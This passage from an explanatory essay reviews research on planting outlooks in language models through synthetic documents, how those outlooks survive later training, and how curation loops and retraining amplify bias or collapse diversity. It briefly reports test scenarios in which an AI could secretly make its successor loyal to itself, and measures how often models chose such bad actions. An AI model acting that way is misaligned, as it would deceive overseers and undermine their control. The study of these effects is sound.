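In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added synthetic documents much earlier and in far larger amounts. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then trained them on another 50 billion tokens in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They trained one model on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, about 1 per cent of the data was synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves either well or badly. Some of the midtraining stories came from Silverbook's team.

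The researchers then asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios, such as one where an AI could secretly make its successor loyal to itself. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any fine-tuning. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the first column but not those in the second.

| Training text | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
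|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then received the same fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by preference training on 270,000 pairs of answers. With a system prompt specifying a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. The outlook survived far more later training than followed the animal documents.

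The opposite outlook did not survive the same later training. Afterwards, the model that had been trained on text about badly behaved AI chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. An outlook seems more likely to last if later training reinforces it or does not address it, although most of the safety examples in this later training concerned misuse by people, not deception by AI.

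The dose was also over a thousand times larger than in the animal experiment, at about 5.5 billion tokens, or one per cent of the training text. But Tice and colleagues found that a tenth of that amount, added at the very end of base training, worked almost as well. After fine-tuning and preference training, the model made bad choices 15.2 per cent of the time with late documents and 13.2 per cent with documents throughout.

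Brazilek and Tidmarsh added documents to a model that could already follow instructions, and they suggest that this order of training explains why their effect was more fragile. The order can't be the whole explanation, because in one of their experiments they started from the base version of Llama, and ordinary fine-tuning still greatly reduced the compassion scores.

Evidence is mixed on the best training stage for adding such data. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person comments to about a tenth of their pretraining documents. The comments were assessments of each text based on a written set of values. Models trained on these comments from the start followed the values better than models trained on them only in midtraining. Adding the comments only in midtraining hardly improved the models' choices in moral dilemmas, but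 it improved resistance to jailbreaks at least as much as adding them from the start.

The researchers then trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All the models followed the values less well afterwards, but those that had learned the values from the start still followed them better than the others. Repeating 3,000 of the earlier safety examples alongside the chemistry examples reversed most of this decline. If a developer keeps even a small part of one person's dataset in each later run, that person's slant may therefore last much longer than the animal experiment suggests.

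More demanding later training can also hide or remove the effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained versions of a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the documents from *Alignment Pretraining*, then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, on tasks such as mathematics and coding. The versions trained on documents about good AI and those trained on documents about bad AI still differed in the expected direction on scenarios similar to the documents. In realistic conversations and on longer tasks, however, they usually behaved about equally well.

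Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of their documents persisted through it, but they rewarded the model for harmless behaviour, so both stages had the same aim. Another experiment on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog (2026) combined 41 million tokens of documents about desired values with between 1,250 and 80,000 fine-tuning examples that served the same purpose. The documents improved the results with every number of examples tested.

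### Later data that disagrees

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) compared later training data compatible with an outlook to later data that contradicted it. The models assigned crews to trading voyages in a fictional world. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter that shares out work fairly, and another described dispatchers who always choose the cheapest crews. The largest model, with 110 billion parameters, trained on 190 million tokens of these documents mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text, and then on about 100 million tokens of general instructions.

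Next, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 8,192 examples in which both principles led to the same choice. In tests where the principles conflicted, the model trained on text about the charter still followed it 90 per cent of the time. Neither the general instructions nor these examples had removed the outlook.

They then repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. In the reverse test, the other model went from choosing the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time to 46 per cent. The first model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change.

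This fits the formula's prediction that contradiction matters more than quantity, but the effect is far stronger than the number of examples alone would suggest. The 164 examples came last and showed the model exactly what to do in the tested situation, whereas most of the earlier text was about dispatchers in general. The result comes mainly from one artificial task, and Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once. In a smaller model that answered without reasoning first, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points when the final stage was ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 8 when it was reinforcement learning.

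*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean, contrasting examples can strengthen a hidden effect that the original data barely produced on its own.

### Whether models discount fabricated text

The rest of a model's training data is unlikely to confirm an invented finding about AI and empathy. A capable model might recognise documents that report such a finding as fabricated and treat them as fiction rather than evidence about the world. Some critics also speculate that a model could conclude that its makers had tried to manipulate it and learn to distrust them. If models discount such text, one author's synthetic documents should influence them less as they improve.

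Tests on current models offer little support for this. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents that promoted false facts. They contradicted the intended story in places and contained obvious signs of machine generation, such as the placeholder "[Name Here]". The researchers had Claude improve one feature at a time. Making the documents consistent and stating the false claims more directly strengthened the trained model's beliefs considerably, while making the documents look realistic had much less effect.

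The apparent credibility of the sources also had little effect. Replacing invented institutions with famous ones, or removing them, changed the results only slightly. Brazilek and Tidmarsh report that appeals to trusted institutions were especially effective in their documents, but they give no figures.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh also argue that the method doesn't depend on deception, because developers already influence models openly through fine-tuning and models respond to text that is obviously synthetic. The stories that Kutasov and colleagues used were clearly fictional and still changed behaviour. Future models could still react differently. The objection applies less to ordinary question-and-answer data, which isn't presented as a report of real events.

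### Dose, stage and later training

Whether an outlook lasts seems to depend most on later training, and more on the content of that training than on its size. Two million conversations that barely touched on one planted outlook left much of it in place, while 164 direct contradictions reversed another. The small dose probably made the animal documents easier to forget, but no study varied the dose, the training stage and the later data together. The evidence for adding documents early is weaker, because *Alignment Pretraining* and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* disagree about how much is lost by adding them later.

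Single-author data is usually added late in training, as a fairly small fine-tuning set. Further training could therefore erode its influence quickly, but often there is none. If the single-author data comes last and directly addresses the questions users ask, it may override a much larger and more varied body of earlier text. However, these studies measured average behaviour, not whether the range of positions narrowed or recovered.

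A developer who wants to correct a model's lean on the minimum wage would probably do better to add a few hundred answers about the minimum wage than thousands about spreadsheets. Those answers need to reach different conclusions from one another. One-sided corrections made the charter model favour the cheapest crews, whereas a mixture with 10 per cent of examples on each side weakened both principles. If one person writes all the corrections from a single point of view, the model may adopt that person's outlook in place of the original author's.

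## What repeated selection by one person does

A developer can use a fine-tuned model to write the data for its successor, then use the successor to write the next dataset. Researchers call this a self-consuming loop. If the same person decides in every round which answers to keep, even a mild preference can build up. Some views also disappear by chance, even when nobody selects answers.

### How chance removes rare views

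Suppose 1 per cent of a model's answers about rent control recommend replacing it with a land tax. A developer collects 200 answers and trains a new model on them alone. The chance that none of the 200 recommends the tax is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. If every new model exactly reproduces the shares in its data, a view that is missing from one round of data can never return.

A view that survives the first round starts the next one with a different share. A single answer in 200 would halve its share to 0.5 per cent, while four would double it to 2 per cent. The chance that the land tax has disappeared rises to 28 per cent after two rounds and about 70 per cent after ten. With 2,000 independent answers, the chance of missing the view in one round falls to about two in a billion. But answers to one person's prompts tend to repeat one another, so the effective sample may be much smaller.

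Shumailov and colleagues, who coined the term *model collapse*, made the problem widely known with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They described an early stage, in which a model loses rare content, and a late stage, in which it loses most of its variety and confuses one concept with another. After nine rounds of training on its own output, one model responded to a prompt about church towers by listing jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

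Researchers don't agree on a definition of collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be after training on the same amount of natural data. By that definition, a model could lose the land-tax view entirely without having collapsed, because the other 99 per cent of answers would be unaffected.

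Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, tested the loop on logic expressions, such as "not (True and False)", which software can check. They trained a small model on 10,000 expressions, all of them true. They then trained a new model on 10,000 expressions written by the first, and repeated this for 50 generations. About 80 per cent of the first model's expressions were true, and by the sixth generation all of them were. Meanwhile, the expressions became more alike, which a measure of accuracy alone would not have shown, and from generation 39 the model wrote only one distinct expression.

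In another test, half of the original expressions were true and half were false, which is about as close as this language comes to two equally common views. Briesch and colleagues ran the loop five times, for ten generations each. Without anyone choosing a direction, one run moved quickly to only true expressions, another moved quickly to only false ones, and a third drifted slowly towards true ones. The other two stayed balanced. Chance can't explain all the lost variety, though, because the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely tokens more likely in every round.

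### Replacing or accumulating data

The developer in the rent-control example discards the old data in every round, which real developers rarely do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued that a loop can avoid collapse if it adds synthetic data to the existing data instead of replacing it.

A short calculation shows why this helps. Suppose the developer starts with 200 human answers, two of which recommend the land tax, and adds 200 generated answers per round without deleting any. The two original answers always remain. Chance also matters less over time, because the new batch makes up half of the data in the first round, a third in the second and a quarter in the third. If p is the view's original share and n is the batch size, round t adds at most

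p(1 − p)/n · 1/(t + 1)²

to the variance of the share. These terms add up to less than 0.65 · p(1 − p)/n, however long the loop runs. A single round of replacement adds p(1 − p)/n, so endless accumulation typically moves the share less than replacing the data once.

Accumulation also slowed the loss of diversity in the logic experiment, but did not stop it. Over 50 generations, diversity fell by 68 per cent when a tenth of the data was replaced each time. When the dataset kept growing instead, diversity fell by 22 per cent if fresh real data made up a tenth of each addition, and by 11 per cent if it made up a quarter. Briesch and colleagues expected every version to lose all its diversity eventually. The calculation above gives a more optimistic result because it assumes each batch is an unbiased sample, whereas a temperature of 0.8 shifts every batch the same way.

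A consistent error of this kind is harder to fix with more data. In *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, Zhang and Chen (2026) studied statistical models that first select the most relevant variables, such as a few genes out of thousands, using labels written by an earlier model. Accumulating data reduced the random error in the ranking of variables, but it could not by itself correct a ranking that the generated labels had already reversed.

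Researchers also disagree about how much synthetic data a loop can tolerate. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. It also describes the objection that many catastrophic scenarios depend on unrealistic training set-ups. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a loop stayed stable when 90 per cent of each round's data was fresh. According to *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), earlier results range from serious harm with a small synthetic share to no collapse, and careful use of synthetic data sometimes helps. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists accumulating real data as one remedy. None of these results involves a person who keeps choosing the same kind of answer.

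### Adding one curator

A *curator* is the person who decides which generated answers to keep. Let p(x) be the probability that the current model writes answer x, and let a(x) be the probability that the curator accepts it, as in the earlier formula for a dataset. The share of x among the accepted answers is p(x) · a(x), divided by the share of all answers that the curator accepts. If the next model reproduces the accepted answers exactly, then

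p_next(x) = p(x) · e^r(x) / E[e^r]

- r(x) is the curator's reward for answer x. Here it is the logarithm of a(x), so that e^r(x) equals a(x).
- E[e^r] is the average of e^r over the current model's answers.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, derived the same update from a different kind of selection. Their example is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each prompt. The user enlarges one, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures. In the general version, the curator sees K candidates and picks candidate x with probability e^r(x) divided by the sum of e^r over all K. This changes the probability of x to

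p_next(x) = p(x) · E[ K · e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(x₁) + … + e^r(x_{K−1})) ]

where x₁ to x_{K−1} are the other candidates. When K is large, the sum in the denominator is close to K · E[e^r]. The two Ks cancel, which leaves the simpler formula.

After t rounds, the probability of an answer x is proportional to p₀(x) · e^(t·r(x)), where p₀ is the original model and r(x) is how strongly the person favors the answer. Preference training with a penalty of β = 1/t for moving away from the original model gives the same distribution. Ten rounds of mild selection therefore have the same effect as one round of preference training with β = 1/10, even though the training data contains no scores or rejected answers.

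Ferbach and colleagues proved that the loop converges to a model that produces only the highest-reward answers, in the same proportions to one another as in the original model. The average of e^r, where r is the reward, rises in each round by an amount at least proportional to its variance, so the loop can settle only when all the remaining answers have the same reward. The theorem requires the original model to give the highest-reward answers nonzero probability.

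With enough rounds of selection, the strength of a curator's preference affects only how quickly other views disappear. A curator who slightly prefers one conclusion about the minimum wage eventually removes the others as completely as a partisan would. A curator who checks only the arithmetic doesn't change the balance of views, provided that arithmetic errors are equally common on each side.

### A worked example

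Suppose half of a model's answers conclude that a higher minimum wage reduces employment and half conclude that it does little harm. The curator's weight e^r favours the job-loss answers by 1.5 to 1, as it would if the curator accepted 60 per cent of them and 40 per cent of the others. Each round multiplies the odds of a job-loss answer by 1.5, so the share of job-loss answers after t rounds is 1.5^t / (1.5^t + 1), which is 60 per cent after one round, 88 per cent after five and 98 per cent after ten.

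The table compares this with two slower loops. In one, the curator chooses between only two answers at a time. In the other, the accepted answers join all the earlier data, including an original human batch of the same size.

| Type of loop | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data replaces old data | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| Replacement, choosing between two answers | 55% | 74% | 89% |
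| New data joins all earlier data | 55% | 64% | 69% |

Keeping old data greatly slows the curator's effect but doesn't change the end result. Each new batch leans further towards job losses than the data that produced it, so the job-loss share keeps rising, though it would take roughly 600 rounds to reach 90 per cent. Keeping old data therefore protects rare views much better against chance than against a curator.

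Selection can also make a view so rare that chance removes it. With replacement, the disfavoured view falls to 0.03 per cent after 20 rounds, or about three answers in a set of 10,000, and ordinary sampling could easily remove those. A fringe view can also become the majority if the curator likes it. With the same 1.5-to-1 advantage, a view that starts at 1 per cent does so in the twelfth round.

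### Mixing in human data

A fixed set of human answers in every round prevents complete collapse. Suppose half of each round's data is a human set split evenly between the two conclusions, and the other half is curated output. If x is the share of job-loss answers, it stops changing when

x = ½ · ½ + ½ · 1.5x / (1 + 0.5x)

The first term is the contribution of the human set, and the second is the share after curation, which makes up the other half. Rearranging gives x² + 0.25x − 0.5 = 0, and the positive solution is 0.593. The share settles near 59 per cent, however many rounds follow. The same calculation for other mixtures gives these long-run shares:

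| Human share of each round's data | Curator favours the view 1.5 to 1 | Curator favours the view 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 87% | 93% |
| 25% | 72% | 83% |
| 50% | 59% | 68% |
| 90% | 51% | 53% |

The human set helps only to the extent that it is balanced. If the same person chose it, it would pull the model back towards that person's idea of balance, and views missing from both the set and the original model would stay missing.

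Ferbach and colleagues proved that, in such mixtures, the average of e^r always ends up at least as high as it started, so the curator still has some influence. They also proved that the model stays within a fixed distance of the human data if curated output makes up less than 1/K of each round, or less than a quarter with four candidates. This guarantee doesn't cover the half-human example, which depends on the equation above.

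They also tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images and a selection rule kept 2,500. When the rule favoured images that a classifier recognised as aeroplanes, the model was producing almost nothing else within ten rounds. In a second test, the rule favoured images that the classifier assigned to any class with high confidence. The shares of the ten classes still became more and more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When two-thirds of the data was real, the shares stayed roughly equal.

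The confidence test is probably more relevant to a well-meaning prompt writer. A rubric that rewards clear and confident answers is neutral on the minimum wage, but if the model usually writes one conclusion more confidently than the other, the rubric will favour that conclusion in every round.

### Adding a second curator

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, asked whether human data is the only way to prevent collapse. In their model, two curators with different preferences share the work. The first makes a fraction q of the selections and the second makes the rest, so the update becomes

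p_next(x) = p(x) · ( q · e^r₁(x) / E[e^r₁] + (1 − q) · e^r₂(x) / E[e^r₂] )

Both curators' favourite answers can provably survive indefinitely without any human data, provided that the two preferences are different enough and no other kind of answer is popular enough to grow. As the preferences become stronger, the shares of the two views approach q and 1 − q, the fractions of the work done by each curator. This outcome is a weighted version of the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for a fair compromise between two parties. Because the weights are the fractions of the work, whoever assigns the work decides what counts as fair.

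If each curator favours their own view by R to 1, this guarantee only applies when R is above 2. Falahati and colleagues do not work out the threshold for milder preferences, but their update makes it possible to calculate one for two opposing views. Let x be the share of the first curator's view. When x is very small, nearly every answer expresses the other view, so E[e^r₁] is about 1 and E[e^r₂] is about R. The first curator's selections then multiply x by R, and the second curator's multiply it by 1/R:

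x_next ≈ x · ( qR + (1 − q)/R )

The view recovers only if the bracket is greater than 1. Multiplying by R and rearranging gives q(R² − 1) > R − 1, and dividing by R² − 1 gives

q > 1/(R + 1)

A view favoured 1.5 to 1 therefore survives only if its curator makes more than 40 per cent of the selections. Under the full update, x stops changing at (q(R + 1) − 1)/(R − 1), which is the view's long-run share if it is between 0 and 1.

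| Strength of both preferences | Minimum share of selections | Long-run share with 45% of selections | Long-run share with 30% of selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1 | 40% | 25% | 0% |
| 2 to 1 | 33% | 35% | 0% |
| 3 to 1 | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| 10 to 1 | 9% | 44% | 26% |

A minority view is safer when both curators have strong opinions. Once a view is rare, the curator who favours it sees mostly opposing answers. A curator with a mild preference will accept many of those, while a committed one will look for the few that express the rare view. A second curator who makes 30 per cent of the selections and has a mild preference slows the minority view's decline from 33 per cent per round to about 8 per cent, but the view still eventually disappears.

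### Averages and compromises

The result depends on the two curators selecting separately. Many projects would average their scores into a single rubric, and the one-curator theorem then applies again. Suppose the first curator's scores count for 55 per cent of the average and each curator favours their own view by 1.5 to 1. The combined rubric favours the first view by only 1.5^0.1, or about 1.04 to 1, but after 100 rounds that view has a share of about 98 per cent. If the curators selected separately in the same proportions, its share would settle at 75 per cent.

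A compromise can also replace both original views. Suppose each curator gives their own view a weight of 1.5, the opposing view 1 and a cautious middle answer 1.3. When the two views are equally common and the middle answer is rare, the average weight is 1.25 for both curators. The middle answer is above this average for both, so its share grows every round until it replaces the two views, although neither curator rates it highest. This calculation also uses the update by Falahati and colleagues, who exclude such cases from their main result by assumption. In one of their simulations, the model converged on a compromise when the two curators' ideal points were close together.

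A project with several curators could therefore end up with bland answers instead of one person's opinions. But if the curators all have the same taste, the update is the same as with a single curator. Ferbach and colleagues mention an image dataset whose documentation warns that its raters were mostly from Western, educated and wealthy societies.

### Tests with several preferences

Falahati and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with two rules that favoured different classes of image. They measured diversity as entropy, which is 0 if every image belongs to one class and 2.30 if all ten classes are equally common. After 25 rounds, entropy was 1.10 when each rule made half the selections, 0.79 when one rule made 40 per cent and 0.04 when it made 30 per cent. Two classes with shares of 30 and 70 per cent would have an entropy of 0.61, so the minority class had nearly vanished. The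 sharp drop resembles the threshold calculated above, but the experiment was not designed to locate a threshold. Using five rules with equal shares raised entropy to 1.69.

In another test, three automated judges of image quality were the curators. Variation in a judge's scores persisted mainly when that judge took part in the selection. When two of the judges made all the selections, variation in the third judge's scores fell about as much as it did under a single judge. A group of curators may preserve the differences its members care about but lose others, such as whether answers about the minimum wage mention unpaid care work.

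The test that most resembled a chatbot used Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model, for 30 rounds. The model wrote 500 answers per round, which one automated judge scored for helpfulness and another for safety. Selecting for only one quality made the other worse, while alternating between them kept both at competitive levels. Alternating also preserved more varied wording, with about 60 per cent of two-word sequences distinct, compared with 47 to 49 per cent under a single judge. The researchers did not measure which positions the answers took, and no human curators took part.

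### What the models assume

These results describe an idealised loop in which the next model reproduces the selected data perfectly, each curator's preferences stay fixed, and the model trains only on its own output. The simple form of the update also assumes many candidates per choice, but this matters little in practice. When Falahati and colleagues varied the number of candidates from 16 to 1,024, the results hardly changed above 256. A filter that accepts or rejects each answer separately doesn't need the assumption.

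The assumption of perfect reproduction is less realistic. The update treats each answer separately, so selecting answers about wages would not change a model's views on prisons. In real models, a slant can spread between subjects, as Graham and colleagues found. Repeated selection on one topic could therefore narrow more of a model's perspective than the theory predicts.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the curator's preferences are fixed. In its model, the curator's taste moves slightly towards the average output each round. The paper cites evidence that biased AI writing assistants can change their users' opinions, and something similar might happen to a prompt writer who reads thousands of generated answers.

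If the curator's preferences are fixed, their favourite answer takes over, no matter how rare it is at first. If their preferences can change, any answer could become the only one left if it starts with a large enough advantage in both the model's output and the curator's taste. The curator then comes to prefer the answer that the model already gives. However, Wei and colleagues prove that with enough human data in every round, the loop reaches the same outcome from any starting point.

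*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that train on real data, their own output and each other's output. If real data makes up a large enough share of each model's training data, the pair settles into a stable state. More curation always brings a model that trains alone closer to its users' preferences. With two models, this effect can weaken or even reverse, because the selected data also changes the other model, whose output then returns to the first. If companies train on one another's published text, a prompt writer may have less control over the result than the one-curator theorem implies.

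### Comparison with real pipelines

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a feedback loop in ChatGPT, whose answers used the word "goblin" 175 per cent more often after the launch of GPT-5.1. The main source was an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the uses of "goblin". In 76.2 per cent of the datasets that OpenAI checked, the reward used to train this personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

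The habit began with a small, unintended preference in one part of training. It spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt, and many examples of it ended up in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it used these words more than GPT-5.4 did.

The case supports the general mechanism more than the exact formulas. An automated reward, rather than a person, made the selections, and it changed a habit of wording, not a position. Some of the spread happened within reinforcement learning, without any reuse of old answers, and OpenAI does not separate this effect from that of reuse. The company broke the loop by removing the reward and filtering the data. It had noticed the problem because users and employees found the goblins strange. They might not have noticed a slightly higher share of answers against the minimum wage.

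Many single-author datasets never enter a loop. Alpaca applied its acceptance rule only once. In the worked example, one round moves the share from 50 to 60 per cent. Self-Instruct had a partial loop, because it reused some earlier output in its prompts but did not retrain the model between rounds. The human-written examples in the same prompts limited how far the process could drift.

Developers who retrain models on their own output usually change the prompts, filters and staff between versions, and few would repeat the same selection ten times. A more realistic case might be three rounds in which a quarter of the data comes from a balanced human set. With a preference of 1.5 to 1, the favoured view's share would rise from 50 to 66 per cent. No study appears to have measured how strongly a typical prompt writer favours one side, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

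## How bias grows over rounds of retraining

A bias can also grow from round to round without anyone selecting the answers. The text may stay fluent, because an answer that blames minimum wages for job losses can be as well written as one that doesn't. If one model blames minimum wages 60 per cent of the time and its successor does so 70 per cent of the time, a check of grammar and coherence would not detect the change.

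Chance can move a view's share up or down, as in the land-tax example. Bias amplification is a consistent shift in one direction, so it must have another cause.

### Sampling and picking the top answer

One cause is the way software turns a model's probabilities into output. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photographs of women who work in healthcare. Two-thirds are labeled "nurse" and one-third "doctor", and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two. A model that samples labels in proportion to their probabilities will keep the two-to-one ratio, but one that always picks the most likely label will call every woman a nurse. If the next model is trained on those labels, its training data will contain no women labeled "doctor".

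Text generators usually fall between these extremes. If the next model reproduces its data exactly, sampling at temperature τ changes the probability of each option x to

p_next(x) ∝ p(x)^(1/τ)

Suppose a single token determines whether an answer predicts job losses, and the model picks the job-loss token 60 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 0.8, each round of retraining raises the odds of that token to the power of 1.25. The share of job-loss answers is then 62 per cent after one round, 78 per cent after five and 98 per cent after ten. At a temperature of 1, the share stays at 60 per cent apart from random variation. The conclusion of a real answer depends on many tokens, so the effect on the model's positions is harder to predict.

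Fresh human data limits the growth. Suppose each round adds m human examples and k examples labelled by the model, and training adds at most δ to the slant already in the data. In the long run, the model's extra slant b can't exceed the share it inherits from its own labels plus δ:

b = b · k/(m + k) + δ

Solving for b gives δ(m + k)/m, which is the upper bound Taori and Hashimoto proved. If the model labels 80 per cent of the new data, the slant can grow to at most five times δ.

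The experiments show that the growth of bias depends heavily on δ. In a set of small photographs, half of which showed dogs, the share that the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds. In a set of pictures of activities that mostly involved women, about 70 per cent of the labels were "female". The first model predicted "female" 90 per cent of the time, and after 16 rounds of retraining this rose to 97 per cent. For activities that mostly involved men, the share of "female" predictions fell.

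GPT-2, a small OpenAI language model, also completed sentences for 13 rounds. With sampling restricted to the more likely tokens, the average number of quotation marks per text rose from 0.4 to 0.6. With beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, above the predicted limit, which assumes that δ never grows.

### Political news from GPT-2

*Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a political slant grows in the same way. The study used 1,518 American news articles from 2012 to 2018, 506 each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The political ratings came from AllSides, which combines the judgements of experts from both parties with those of the public.

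The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-2 on these articles to produce generation 0. They then prompted this model with each article's title and with successive 64-token pieces of its text, having it write the next 64 tokens each time. They joined the continuations into one synthetic article per original. They trained generation 1 on the 1,518 synthetic articles alone and repeated the process up to generation 10.

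A separate model, RoBERTa, classified the political lean of the results. The researchers trained it on other articles from the same collection, after removing author and outlet names. It scored 0.92 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy when tested on unseen articles. Its labels described outlets, though, so "right-leaning" means an article resembles the output of right-leaning outlets.

Before GPT-2 was fine-tuned, the classifier rated 46.8 per cent of its articles as right-leaning and 47.9 per cent as centrist. Fine-tuning on the balanced human articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7 per cent. Over the synthetic rounds that followed, this share climbed to 67.6 per cent by generation 6 and then levelled off. The centrist share stayed at about 35 per cent throughout those rounds, so the right-leaning articles gained almost entirely by replacing left-leaning ones, which nearly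 disappeared.

Wang and colleagues did not curate the generated text, but they used deterministic generation, which strongly favors likely text because it removes all randomness from the choice of tokens. By the argument about nurses and doctors, a small initial bias should grow fastest in this setting, so the result may exaggerate what would happen with ordinary sampling.

The quality of the text fell during this run. One original article, from NBC News, explained why Donald Trump would find it hard to soften his position on immigration, and the classifier rated it as left-leaning with 99 per cent confidence. In generation 0, "undocumented immigrants" became "illegal immigrants". By generation 4, the text repeatedly called the president "a man of action" and attributed a ban on travellers from Muslim countries to Barack Obama. The classifier now rated it as right-leaning with 99 per cent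 confidence. By generation 10, most of the article was the words "the president" repeated. The classifier was trained on real journalism, so its ratings are weak evidence of the political leaning of such text.

### Separating slant from collapse

Wang and colleagues tried three remedies to find out whether the slant was just a symptom of model collapse. The first, proposed by Taori and Hashimoto, was to overfit the model by training it for five times as long. A model that has nearly memorised its data tends to reproduce the original proportions even when it always picks the top answer. In the earlier experiment with beam search, overfitting had cut the final number of quotation marks from 5.7 to 0.8. In the political experiment, it slowed the growth of the slant in early generations but not later ones, and it made the text even less coherent.

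The other two remedies used human data. Preservation put a random tenth of the real articles back into every round, and accumulation kept all the earlier datasets. Both prevented most of the decline in quality. At generation 10, the right-leaning share was 41.9 per cent with preservation and 42.7 per cent with accumulation, both lower than before any fine-tuning.

Preservation failed in a second experiment, which started from 1,518 centrist articles. The text remained coherent, but the share of centrist output rose from 72.9 per cent in generation 0 to 88.2 per cent in generation 10. Wang and colleagues treat this as evidence that bias can grow without collapse. However, all the human articles were centrist, so the model was moving closer to its human data, not beyond it. It might have learned the articles' style more thoroughly through repeated exposure to them.

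Under either interpretation, if a developer protects a model from collapse by keeping a reserve of examples that one person wrote or chose, the model's text may stay coherent while the model moves steadily towards that person's position.

Wang and colleagues also looked for separate causes of changes in political lean and text quality inside the model. Across 66 fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, they tested whether changes in the weights of each of 9,216 neurons were associated with either change. They found an association with political lean for 3,243 neurons and with text quality for 1,033, with 389 neurons in both groups. Two unrelated groups of these sizes would share about 364 neurons by chance, so the overlap is close to what separate mechanisms would produce.

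With a 5 per cent threshold, about 460 neurons would normally pass each test by chance. When the researchers used the neurons' activity instead of their weights, 3,062 were related to the slant but only two to quality. Two is far fewer than chance alone would normally produce, so the significance levels may be unreliable. The researchers also didn't alter any neurons to see whether the slant changed. The evidence is consistent with separate mechanisms but doesn't establish them.

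Their proposed mechanism is that the adjustment that best reduces a model's error sometimes also strengthens an existing bias. Let θ_b be the biased part of the model's weights, and ∇L the direction in which the training error rises fastest. The key quantity is

c = (θ_b / ‖θ_b‖) · ∇L

Training moves the weights against ∇L. If c is negative, this step makes the biased part larger. More data would reduce accidental losses of rare text but would not remove this effect.

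A simulation illustrates this with numbers between 0 and 1 instead of text. The original model's data averaged 0.6 and the new data averaged 0.5. Each round gave extra weight to values to which the current model already gave a high probability, and the model drifted back towards 0.6 while its range shrank. Without the extra weight, it stayed at 0.5. After the first round, this weighting squares every probability, which is the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.5 in the earlier formula. The simulation assumes that training favours familiar content and shows what would follow.

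### Gender and occupation

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) argue in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* that bias grows before ordinary measures show any serious loss of quality, and that it could serve as an early warning of collapse.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. The model then generated new biographies for the next round of training. In the seeded version, it received the first 30 tokens of a real biography and wrote the rest, so nearly half of the text was still human-written. In the few-shot version, it received three real biographies from a profession and wrote a new one. Both versions used a temperature of 0.9.

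To measure bias, the researchers had each model read real biographies and choose between the correct profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. For each profession c, they calculated the difference in accuracy between men's and women's biographies, and then combined the differences into one equal-opportunity gap:

gap = √( (1/28) · Σ_c (accuracy for men − accuracy for women)² )

The test of general ability was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. The table shows the runs in which each round continued training the previous round's model, next to a control that kept training on the same human biographies and had one round fewer.

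| Further rounds | Seeded: MMLU | Seeded: gap | Few-shot: MMLU | Few-shot: gap | Human text: MMLU | Human text: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 |
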